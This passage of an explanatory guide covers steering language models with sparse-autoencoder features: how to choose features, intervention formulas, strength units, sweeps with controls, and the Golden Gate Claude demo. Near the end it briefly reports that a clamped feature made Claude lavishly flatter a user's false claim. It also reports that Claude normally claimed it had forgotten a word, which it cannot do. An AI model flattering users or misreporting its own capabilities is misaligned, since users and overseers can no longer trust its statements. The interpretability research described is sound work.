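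In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team lists this kind of contrast and automatic labelling as the two main existing ways to find features for steering, and describes two cases of steering Qwen3 models. In the first, a model answered an English prompt with some Chinese mixed in. The team ranked the features by their activity on the faulty answer and found a Chinese-language feature, number 6159. Suppressing it while the model wrote removed the Chinese and kept the intended English answer. In the second, a model had to continue a story in modern Chinese. Turning up feature 36398, which the team associates with classical Chinese, shifted the continuation to a classical literary style.

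Neither case demonstrates the contrast. Feature 6159 came from a ranking on a single answer, with nothing to subtract, and the team doesn't explain how it found 36398 or give a success rate for either feature. But the classical-Chinese case is useful for showing how to plan a contrast. If the positive set were classical poems and the negative set modern news, features for poetry, nature and old age would all get a high Δ. Rewriting the same stories in both styles would keep most of those features from ranking high, since the two sets would then differ in little except style.

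A second negative set can also help rule out features that are too general. Small instruct models tend to answer questions like "what fascinates you?" with the same few words about consciousness and existence. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) looked for the features behind this habit by comparing answers containing those words with other answers to the same questions, and with answers to practical requests, such as for recipes. A feature for personal questions in general would stand out against the recipes, but much less against the other answers to the personal questions.

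For languages, the usual negative set is text in other languages, ideally translations of the same sentences. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) uses random tokens instead. It takes 100 sentences in the target language and, for each one, draws a random token sequence of similar length from the model's vocabulary. It keeps the features that are active somewhere in every sentence, then discards those that are also active in every random sequence. The random sequences have no grammar or meaning, so a feature that is active in all of them probably has nothing to do with the language.

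On Llama 3.1 8B, this removed nearly all the candidates and left fewer than five features per language. Wong and colleagues closely examined four languages other than English, and for each one the strongest remaining feature was active almost only on text in that language. Removing a language's top two feature directions from the residual stream made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had a negligible effect on other languages. But removing the English directions had almost no effect at most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model's general concepts are closely tied to English, which would spread English over many features.

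They then steered three models with these features. The prompt asked for a translation without naming the target language, and the score was the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Over twelve languages, the method averaged 21.8, compared with 20.5 for a vector computed from raw activations using parallel translations. Naming the language in the prompt scored higher, at 30.8. On a second task, answering questions about an English passage, naming the language scored only 10.8, while the steered models averaged 19.4. Without the random-token step, the share of translations in the right language on Llama fell by a factor of about 18.

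Filtering with random tokens may not work for other concepts. If the target were anger, for example, it would probably leave many features for ordinary English sentences on the list.

Even with a well-chosen contrast, the top feature may not be the best one to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the features with the highest statistical scores were consistently not the best choice. Features whose directions were close to a probing direction, meaning one that separates texts with the property from texts without it, tended to steer about equally well. One likely reason is that a wide dictionary can split a concept among several features, so it makes sense to look at the first dozen candidates.

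### Starting from the output

The last two methods start from the text that activates a feature. You can also start from the words that the feature makes the model more likely to write. The model's final step, the unembedding, has a vector for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of that vector with the normalised residual stream gives the token's logit, a score that the model converts into a probability. Since steering adds a feature direction to the stream, you can apply the same step to the direction alone:

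score of token t = uₜ · N(d)

Here uₜ is the token's vector, d is the feature direction and N is the model's final normalisation. This technique is called the logit lens, and the highest-scoring tokens are the feature's promoted tokens. For example, suppose "bridge" has the vector (1, 2) and "soup" has (2, −1). With N left out for simplicity, the direction d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) from the toy dictionary gives them scores of 2.2 and 0.4, so the feature promotes "bridge" more strongly. A single matrix multiplication gives the scores for every feature and token. You can then search for a concept by choosing a few words typical of it and sorting the features by how strongly they promote those words.

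Many features have no clear set of promoted tokens. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, counted those that do. A feature passed if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation of them, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over the layers, about 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. The share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again towards the end. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from almost nothing in the early layers to more than half in the last. The percentages depend on the cutoffs Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern across layers changed little when they varied the cutoffs.

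They also tested whether these features affect those tokens. They set each feature to zero on the passage that activated it most and measured how much the logit of its top token changed. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features without coherent tokens. They measured only the size of the change, so this confirms that the feature influences the token's logit but doesn't show that the feature raises it.

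A feature without coherent tokens can still affect the model's computation. Liu and Deng found features that mainly influence which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to. Removing one of these features changed the attention pattern far more than removing a comparison feature. The logit lens misses this effect because it skips the layers between the feature and the output.

You can include those layers by turning the feature up and running the model. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) did this on 32 random prompts and recorded the average change in each token's logit. A language model then wrote a label from the most affected tokens. One feature in the paper is active mainly on text about business competition, but it promotes words about war. You need both descriptions to guess that the feature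 is for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

They then compared labels based on a feature's outputs with the usual labels, which are based on texts that activate the feature. For each feature, they generated one set of texts with it turned up and two sets with other, randomly chosen features turned up. A judge model read the label and had to pick the matching set, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with labels from activating texts, 57% with labels from the logit lens and 55% with labels from the measured changes. Labels from activating texts better predicted which new sentences would activate the feature, and combining the sources worked best on both tests.

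### A label doesn't predict what steering will do

The 49% reflects the main pitfall in choosing a feature to steer on. An ordinary label describes when the feature is active, but steering depends on how later layers respond when its value increases, and that response may not match the label.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a Gemma 2 feature, 9508 at layer 8, that responds to the word "primary" and whose top promoted tokens are all forms of that word. When they amplified it as the model continued "She saw a", the model wrote about a teacher at moderate strength and kept repeating "school" at high strength, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature had changed how the model represented its input. By contrast, feature 8827 at layer 22 promotes "hair" without being most active on that word, and at the right strength the model wrote a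 fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

They measure the difference with two scores. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate a feature most strongly that are also among its 20 promoted tokens. For the output score, they turn the feature up on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions:

output score ≈ (1 − r/V) · p

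Here r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The full definition subtracts the same quantity computed without steering, which is close to zero on a neutral prompt. The bracket is nearly 1 for any token near the top of the ranking, so the score is roughly the probability of the best promoted token. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, while the "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005.

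Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random features at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, this pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

This helps explain the coherent tokens that Liu and Deng found in Gemma's early layers. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them, so the logit lens can make a feature that detects "primary" look like one that promotes it. Llama 3.1 8B uses separate vectors, and its early layers showed almost no coherent promoted tokens. A coherent list of promoted tokens in an early layer of Gemma is therefore weak evidence that steering on the feature will work.

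Features with high output scores steered better. Without any selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens that the feature promotes. For features with an output score above 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Using only features from later layers gave about 0.8, so layer depth doesn't fully explain the improvement. However, this test counts the same 20 promoted tokens that the output score is based on, and a feature that promotes them after one neutral prompt will probably promote them after others too.

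AxBench is a better test. A language model rates each steered answer on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the benchmark combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 2. On the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold gains over the unfiltered run. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their results with the lower SAE scores published in the AxBench paper. The filtered average also excludes every concept whose feature scored below 0.1. For those concepts, the output score helps you avoid a poor feature, but you still have to find a better one.

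In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries with more interpretable features are better for steering. They trained 90 dictionaries, 30 for each of three models, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each dictionary's labels with a detection-style test and its steering with AxBench's measure, using 100 features per dictionary. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, which means that the dictionary with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of all pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

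The correlation was highest in the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. It fell to 0.18 for an L0 of 160, though each of these figures comes from only 15 dictionaries. Above an L0 of 500, it was slightly negative but not clearly different from zero. Most open releases have an L0 of 150 or less, so interpretability may be a somewhat better guide for them than the overall figure suggests. It is still a weak guide, and the correlation is for averages over whole dictionaries, not for individual features within the same dictionary.

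Paulo and colleagues compared individual features at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B and found a slight tendency for features whose activity was hard to describe to have effects that were easier to describe. One such feature makes the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, so a search of ordinary labels would probably miss it.

Wang and colleagues also propose selecting features for steering by turning each one up and measuring how much the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens changes, in either direction. Selecting features with large changes gave steering scores 52.5% higher on average than selecting by output score. Part of the advantage may come from trying several groups of features for each dictionary and keeping the best. The measure also doesn't depend on the concept, so it can weed out features that do very little,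 but not those that strongly promote the wrong thing.

After this selection, the correlation with interpretability disappeared, and Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. But their outline of the method describes comparing interpretability with the *gain* from selection. A dictionary that already steered well has less room to improve, so the result is weaker evidence than it first appears.

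A feature's effect can also change with the steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied feature 26221 in the Qwen Team's layer-20 dictionary for Qwen3 1.7B. It was most active on answers with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then steered the instruct model with it on eight questions such as "Are you sentient?", with 12 answers per question at each strength. The table compares it with feature 22082, whose label is about humans creating art. They tested feature 22082 on six other prompts, made up of three open-ended questions and three practical requests, such as a request for a tomato soup recipe. A strength of 1,000 means adding a vector of length 1,000 to activations whose average length over the prompt is about 1,577.

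| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 26221: answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Feature 22082: answers with philosophical words | 0% | 10% | 50% | 99% | 92% |

Feature 22082 behaves much as expected of a feature that promotes philosophical language. Turning up feature 26221 makes disclaimers rarer, so it doesn't behave like a feature that promotes them. At +500, the model instead described itself as deep in contemplation. But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength had reasonably varied wording and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so some of the change is due to degraded text.

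A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Turning feature 3997 down cut disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers. The share of answers using a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, and the vocabulary stayed as varied as before. It isn't clear how common this is. A screen of 50 Qwen features found no further convincing case, but the model's text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style. The labels also came from the models' own answers, and labels based on a large collection of text might have been more accurate.

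The usual automatic tests for broken text look for loops and very short outputs. They detected no failures when steering at +500, although vocabulary had fallen to less than half its normal variety. Catching this requires measuring variety or reading the outputs.

The other check is to steer along random directions. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features at once, 7 of 72 answers had invented codes in place of content such as the ingredients of a soup. With random directions that disturbed the activations by the same amount, this happened in only 6 of 2,400 answers, so the codes were an effect of suppressing those particular features. But the random directions also reduced vocabulary variety by about a third, so a change in the output alone doesn't show that a feature did anything specific.

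### Accepting a candidate

Before relying on a feature, you can check it in four steps:

1. Read activating texts from the whole range of values. Include some where the feature is barely active. If the concept fits only the strongest examples, the feature may stand for something broader, or for several things.

2. Try near misses. For a classical-Chinese feature, these could be modern Chinese texts about ancient history, which share the subject but not the style. Also try classical Chinese on an unlikely subject, such as train timetables. The feature should be inactive on the first group and active on the second.

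3. Look at the promoted tokens. It's better to measure them by turning the feature up than to rely on the logit lens, especially in an early layer. An incoherent list counts against a feature for a topic, but less so against one for a tone or style, which may have no typical words.

4. Do a trial steer. Use prompts that have nothing to do with the concept, and try several strengths in both directions (how to set them is a problem of its own). Run the same prompts with a random direction of the same length and with an unrelated feature. Then mix up the outputs and see whether you, or a judge model, can pick out the ones that show the concept. They should also still answer the prompt in normal, varied language.

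A feature that passes the first two checks but fails the trial steer may still be useful for detecting the concept in text. For steering, you can try the next candidate on the list or search again in a later layer.

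## Changing a feature's value, and by how much

To try steering on a feature, you need a rule for changing the activation and a number that sets the strength of the change. Published experiments differ in both, so a strength copied from one may have no effect on your model or turn its answers into gibberish.

### Four interventions

For a given feature and token, let x be the activation, f the feature's value and d the feature direction. Steering replaces x with a new activation x′, which the later layers process as usual.

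| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Add a multiple α of the direction | x′ = x + αd |
| Clamp the value to v | x′ = x + (v − f)d |
| Scale the value by m | x′ = x + (m − 1)fd |
| Set the value to zero | x′ = x − fd |

All four move x along the same line. Setting the value to zero is the same as clamping with v = 0 or scaling with m = 0.

*Qwen-Scope* gives the addition formula, with a negative α to suppress a feature. Templeton and colleagues instead clamp the feature to a chosen value. They sometimes use a negative value, which their encoder never outputs, and this pushes the model's activation backwards along the feature direction. When they did this with a feature for errors in code, Claude 3 Sonnet predicted the output that a buggy program would have had without the bug.

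Addition needs only the feature direction. The other three also need f, so you have to run the encoder on every token you steer. With a JumpReLU dictionary you can compute f from that feature's own weights and threshold. With TopK you need the values of all the features, because f is zero unless it is among the k largest.

### Why the reconstruction error goes back in

Templeton and colleagues describe clamping in a more roundabout way. They split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and the error e = x − x̂, change one feature value in the reconstruction, and add the error back unchanged. Jørgensen and Hansen follow the same procedure. Because the decoder just sums the feature directions, changing one value from f to v changes the reconstruction by (v − f)d, so the result is:

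x′ = x̂ + (v − f)d + e = x + (v − f)d

If you left out e, the model would lose whatever the SAE failed to rebuild, on every token. For Claude 3 Sonnet that could be up to 35% of the variance. The output could then change even if you clamped the feature to the value it already had, so you couldn't tell how much of any change came from the feature.

In the toy dictionary, feature 3 has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a value of 5.2 on the activation (3.2, 4.1). Clamping the value to 20 changes the reconstruction from (3.12, 4.16) to (12, 16). Adding back the reconstruction error, (0.08, −0.06), gives (12.08, 15.94). You get the same result by adding 20 − 5.2 = 14.8 times the direction, or (8.88, 11.84), to the original activation.

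### Tokens on which the feature is inactive

A token with the activation (5, 0.5) has dot products of 5, 0.5 and 3.4 with the three directions, so the encoder keeps only feature 1, and feature 3 has a value of zero. Clamping feature 3 to 20 now adds 20 units of its direction, giving (17, 16.5). A fixed addition of 14.8 still adds 14.8 units, giving (13.88, 12.34).

| Intervention on feature 3 | Units added where its value is 5.2 | Units added where its value is 0 |
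|---|---|---|
| Add 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Clamp to 20 | 14.8 | 20 |
| Scale by 3.85 | 14.8 | 0 |
| Set to zero | −5.2 | 0 |

Clamping to a high value therefore makes the largest change to text that has nothing to do with the concept, which is how a model can end up discussing a bridge when asked about cooking. Scaling can't do that, because it has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive. It is better suited to strengthening or weakening a concept that is already present.

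A narrow feature is inactive on almost every token, so clamping it to 20 and adding 20 have nearly the same effect on an ordinary prompt. The effects differ once the model starts writing about the concept and the feature activates on its own. Adding 20 then raises a natural value of 5.2 to 25.2, while clamping keeps it at 20. Clamping also removes the feature's natural variation, so later layers can no longer use it to identify which tokens are about the concept.

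It isn't clear which works better in general. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) found that clamping made the concept appear in more answers without making them less fluent, but the AxBench paper had reported the opposite for Gemma models.

The choice of formula also affects what you can conclude from suppressing a feature. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing on tokens where it is inactive, but adding −5.2 times its direction can change those tokens a lot. For example, it turns the unrelated activation (5, 0.5) into (1.88, −3.66). Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used addition to suppress three Qwen features, and the model then put invented codes in recipes. They concluded that the three features are jointly necessary for writing concrete content. Setting the features to zero would test that claim more directly, since it removes only what they were contributing.

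### Which layer, which tokens, how many features

A feature direction is specific to the place in the model where the SAE was trained, so choosing a layer means choosing a dictionary. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) compared layers for another kind of steering vector, the difference between the average activations on texts with and without a concept. Steering changed the next-token probabilities in a similar way even in early layers, but the tokens it made most likely were more closely related to the concept in middle and late layers.

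Most experiments steer every token. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, for example, add the vector throughout the prompt, including the special tokens of the chat format, and then to each token of the reply as the model generates it. You can instead steer only the reply, so that the model processes the question without steering. The last token of the prompt then needs steering too, because the model predicts the first token of the reply from it. Steering only the prompt can still affect the reply, since attention carries information forward from the altered tokens, but the effect may fade in a long answer.

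Some models give the first token a far longer activation than any other token. The Qwen Team removed such outliers from the SAEs' training data. They were most common in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, especially on the first token. Adding a vector of ordinary length to such an activation makes little difference. Clamping is riskier, because the encoder has to produce a value for an activation unlike those it was trained on. If it produced 900, clamping to 20 would subtract 880 units. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp every token in Gemma 2 9B, including the first, and still steer successfully, so clamping the first token isn't always harmful. Running the experiment with and without the first token is an easy way to check.

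Steering on several features at once moves the activation further than steering on one at the same strength. If you add α times each direction, the total change has this length:

|α| · ‖d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …‖

If three directions of length 1 are at right angles to each other, their sum has length √3, or about 1.73. The three Qwen features overlap slightly, so their sum has length 1.91. Steering on all three at a strength of 500 each therefore moves the activation by about 955, nearly as far as a strength of 1,000 on one feature.

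When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered on all three features at +500, 89% of the answers to practical requests contained philosophical words. None did when they steered on the top-ranked feature alone at +500, but 56% did when they steered on it at +1,000. More than half of the apparent advantage of combining features therefore came from moving the activation further.

### Units of strength

Papers state steering strength in at least three ways. Jørgensen and Hansen give the raw feature value, and clamp features of Gemma 2 9B to values between 100 and 575. Templeton and colleagues give multiples of the feature's largest observed value on the SAE's training data. They usually try multiples from −10 to 10, and they clamped the bridge feature to 10 times that maximum. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen scale each direction to length 1, so their strength is the length of the added vector. They choose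 its range by comparing it with the length of the model's activations.

These units measure different things. Suppose the largest observed value of feature 3 in the toy dictionary is 8. Clamping the feature to 20 sets it to 2.5 times its maximum. The clamp adds a vector 2.8 times as long as the activation on the token (3.2, 4.1), and 4 times as long on (5, 0.5). For another feature in the same dictionary with a maximum of 40, a value of 20 would be quite normal. To convert between the units, you need the feature's maximum, the length of its direction and the typical length of an activation at that layer.

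Activation length varies a lot between models:

| Model | Average activation length on the prompts | Range of strengths tested | Largest strength as a share of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1,577 | ±1,000 | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 772 | ±400 | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | ±10 | 29% |

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose these ranges. A strength of 10 was enough to change Llama's answers, but on Qwen it would be less than 1% of the average activation length and would probably do nothing. Activation length also tends to grow from layer to layer, so the same strength makes a proportionally smaller change in later layers.

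Average length can also be misleading. The Qwen average includes the first token of the prompt, which may be an outlier. If 19 tokens had length 800 and the first had length 16,000, the average would be 1,560, almost twice the length of a typical token. Activations in Qwen's replies had an average length of about 840, so a strength of 1,000 added a vector longer than the average activation. The median length, excluding the first token, is a safer reference.

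Multiples of the maximum also have problems, because the maximum depends on how much text you check and what kind, and adding more text can only raise it. Some dictionaries also use rescaled activations. Templeton and colleagues, for example, multiply activations by a constant so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. You have to convert a feature value from such a dictionary back to the original scale before adding anything to the model's activations.

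Steering needs values several times higher than the feature's maximum on real text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they change only one feature, whereas on real text several related features would be active together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

It is best to report a result with the raw number, its multiple of the feature's maximum, and its share of the median activation length. The multiple shows how unusual the value is for that feature, and the share shows how much of the original activation is left.

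### What happens as strength increases

At low strengths, steering usually has no visible effect. At higher strengths the concept appears in the answers, and beyond that the text becomes repetitive and then breaks down. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain much of this with a simplified model in which the steered activation goes straight to the unembedding. Steering then adds αs to the logit of each token, where s is the token's logit-lens score for the steering direction, without the normalisation. If p is the token's original probability, the new probability is proportional to:

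p · e^(αs)

In the previous section's example, "bridge" had a score of 2.2 for feature 3 and "soup" had 0.4. We now add a third word, "tower", with a score of 1.2, and assume the prompt is about cooking, so "soup" starts out far more likely than the other two.

| Strength α | "soup" | "tower" | "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| 4 | 3% | 7% | 90% |

As steering gets stronger, the probability of "tower" first rises and then falls. A token's probability rises as long as its score is above the average score, weighted by the current probabilities, and that average goes up as the model shifts towards "bridge". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern in their simplified model, and they observed it in real models too. At a moderate strength, many words related to the concept are likely, and the model can still write varied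 sentences about it. At a high strength, the model picks from the same one or few words at nearly every step, so the text becomes repetitive.

Real models also normalise the activation before the unembedding, so only its direction matters, apart from learned constants. The longer the added vector, the less the prompt affects that direction. The toy activations (3.2, 4.1) and (5, 0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.69, which rises to 0.99 after clamping feature 3 to 20 on both. The later layers then receive almost the same information from two different tokens. With a large enough strength, the model makes the same prediction whatever the prompt.

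Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models. At each strength, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The share of answers with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. In some cases it dropped because the most likely token had become a punctuation mark.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also measured the loss on a million tokens of ordinary web text. It was lowest without steering, rose with steering in either direction and levelled off at large strengths. Near zero, the theory predicts that the increase in loss is proportional to α², so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the increase. That is a good reason to use the lowest strength that works (later sections cover measured losses of ability). The theory covers difference-of-means vectors and leaves SAE features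 to future work, so the details may not carry over.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results with SAE features look broadly similar, though the usable range varies. Steering on feature 3997 of Gemma 2 2B at −200, about a quarter of the activation length, left the vocabulary intact, but at −400 the vocabulary was 36% as varied as normal. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering at +10, their strongest setting, put scientific and AI-related vocabulary into 50–80% of answers to practical requests. Most of those answers still had no repeated phrases, and their vocabulary was slightly more varied than without steering.

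### Running a sweep

A strength sweep repeats an experiment at a series of strengths. You can start with widely spaced strengths, such as 0, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the median activation length in both directions, then add strengths in between where the answers change. The sweep uses the same prompts at every strength, including zero, and samples several answers to each. Including some practical requests shows whether the concept spreads into unrelated text and whether the model can still do an ordinary task.

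The best strength also depends on the prompt. In Louapre's experiment with an Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a strength of 8 worked on "Who are you?" and 11 produced gibberish. When the prompt asked for business ideas, the tower didn't appear until the strength reached 11. An average over prompts can hide this difference, so it helps to look at each prompt separately.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output clearly breaks down, then searching below it for the strength that brings in the concept most often while keeping the loss in quality under a fixed limit. The chosen strength then needs testing on new answers, because the best score from, say, 20 strengths is partly luck. Jørgensen and Hansen dealt with this by cross-validation. For each feature, they generated 20 answers at each strength, used some of the answers to choose the strength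 and the rest to score it, and repeated this with different splits. They chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used a single strength for all features.

For each run, you should log:

- the exact model and dictionary, the layer, the feature number, the formula, the strength with its unit, which tokens you steered and the sampling settings
- the full text of every answer
- how often the concept appears, according to a judge model or a word list
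- how often the text breaks down, and how varied its vocabulary is compared with unsteered answers to the same prompts
- the average log-probability that the unsteered model gives to the steered text
- how much the steering changes the length and direction of the activation.

The full answers matter because each automatic measure can miss something. A word list counts words that the model repeats from the question, such as "emotions" in answer to "Can you feel emotions?" Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen classify an answer as broken if it has under 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or contains a run of at least 21 identical characters. This test misses repeated phrases, so they also count the answers that have no repeated five-word sequence and in which more than 60% of the words are distinct. That percentage tends to fall as texts get longer, so comparisons are fairer between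 answers of similar length.

The log-probability catches failures that the test for broken text can miss. When the recipes filled up with invented codes, the test flagged only 4% of the answers, but the unsteered model assigned the text a far lower probability than normal. A high log-probability doesn't mean that the text is good, though. Repetitive text can also score highly, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared several times.

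At high strength, a concept may also appear less often because the text has broken down, rather than because the feature suppresses it. Qwen's feature 2932 has a label about metaphysical questions. At +1,000, only 1.4% of answers contained philosophical words, but 89% of the answers were loops or jumbles of words, which left hardly any coherent text for the concept to appear in.

### Controls

A sweep needs the same two controls as a trial steer, a random direction and an unrelated feature, at every strength.

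You can make a random direction by drawing each of its numbers from a normal distribution and dividing the vector by its length. The added vector should be as long as the one in the real experiment. With addition, you can use the same α if the feature direction also has length 1. A clamp adds a different amount to each token, so you have to record v − f at every position and add that much of the random direction there. You should check that the control changes the length and direction of the whole activation by about as much as the feature does, since a feature that already points partly along the activation will lengthen it more than a random direction will.

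One random direction isn't enough as a control, because some do more damage than others. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen started with 5 and later used 50. If the concept appears in 40% of answers when steering on your feature and in at most 2% when steering on any of the 50 random directions, the feature is very likely responsible.

An unrelated feature is often a stricter control, because the model's activations use its direction. It also needs to be matched by the length of the added vector, since clamping two features to ten times their own maximum can move the activation by very different distances.

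Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran a control of this kind for the three Qwen features whose suppression had produced invented codes in 7 of 72 answers. They chose five other groups of three features that were active on practical requests but unrelated to the philosophical vocabulary. Each group's combined vector was about as long as the original. Suppressing these groups at the same strength produced no invented codes in 360 answers. Between 8% and 54% of answers failed the test for broken text, depending on the group, compared with 4% for the original three features. Of these two effects, only the invented codes were specific to the original features.

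## The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration and its repetition on open models

The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The team chose the model's middle layer because they expected it to contain interesting, abstract features. They preferred the residual stream partly because it has fewer numbers per token than the MLP layer, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. They used only text as training data and included no conversations in Claude's chat format.

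### Finding and checking the bridge feature

The team couldn't read through 34 million features, so they mostly searched with short prompts. They gave the model a phrase about the concept, picked one token, and looked at the labels of the features with the highest values on that token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", feature 31,164,353 came first. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. All five fit the prompt, so the team needed other texts to tell them apart.

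Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well about 1,000 examples of text on which the top feature was active matched the label, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clean match. Examples with high feature values matched the label closely, and the match got worse as the values fell.

The team next tested the feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, with any English in brackets removed. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average value of any feature in the dictionary. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, which Claude 3 Sonnet can process, even though the SAE had not been trained on images. Some features are active on almost any picture, so the team discarded those that were also active on a photo of Taylor Swift, and the bridge feature ranked first among the rest.

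These checks mostly test specificity, meaning whether the bridge is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably the feature activates when the bridge is present, and they offer the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check.

They then clamped the feature to 10 times its largest observed value on every token and asked the model about its physical form. Claude normally answers that it has no physical form, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. The steered model called itself "the iconic bridge itself", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*. This answer fit the feature's label, even though the label was based only on texts that activate the feature, which don't include questions about physical form.

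Steering also worked on more abstract features. When the team clamped a feature for sycophantic praise to 5 times its maximum activation, Claude lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". When asked to forget a word, Claude normally claimed to have done so, although a transformer can't forget a word on request. The team then clamped a feature that is active on descriptions of inner conflict and dilemmas to twice its maximum, and Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. This effect would have been hard to predict from the feature's label, which has no reference to honesty.

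Features also steered better than another method in a small comparison. For each of seven features that had steered successfully, Templeton and colleagues built a second steering vector by taking the activations on one or two texts with the concept and subtracting those on one or two texts without it. The second vector worked about as well in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. But they had picked all seven features because they worked, and one or two examples is very few for the other method. They say it might do as well or better with more examples.

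### The public demo

The paper came out on 21 May 2024. Later that week, Anthropic added a steered version of the model, called Golden Gate Claude, to its chat website, where users could open it by clicking a bridge logo. If you asked how to spend $10, it would suggest driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. If you asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

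In *Golden Gate Claude*, the blogger Simon Willison describes asking for names for a pet pelican and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion. He also quotes a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, with instructions to pour the chocolate over a "bridge/brick combination" and a note that pedestrians will still be able to walk across. The demo ended after about 24 hours.

Anthropic said it wanted people to see the impact interpretability research can have. It called the intervention a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. It saw the ability to find and alter features as a reason to be more confident that researchers are starting to understand how language models work.

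The intervention set a single feature's value on each token, but its effect on the text was much less precise. The steered model mentioned the bridge even where it was irrelevant, such as in response to a request for a pretzel recipe.

The demo is still good evidence that the feature causes the model to write about the bridge, because the weights and instructions were the same as usual and the theme came up in answers to many kinds of questions from the public. It didn't test whether the feature is useful. Templeton and colleagues write that they aimed to establish that features have the expected causal effects, rather than to get the best steering performance, and that their work doesn't show that any feature is useful for safety.

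The demo also did not show that other concepts would be as easy to steer on. The bridge feature was one of four that the team chose because they were straightforward to interpret. The bridge is also a famous landmark, and whether a dictionary has a feature for a concept depends heavily on how often the concept appears in text. For single-word concepts such as animals and chemical elements, the chance of finding a dedicated feature reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, which has about 12 million live features, that frequency is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. Claude could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them.

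Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment because Anthropic had released neither the model nor the dictionary. They could soon try steering in other ways, such as a chat preview that combined Llama 3 8B Instruct with an SAE, which Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes. But when Louapre attempted his own version of the bridge demo in November 2025, he knew of no public reproduction.

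### The Eiffel Tower Llama

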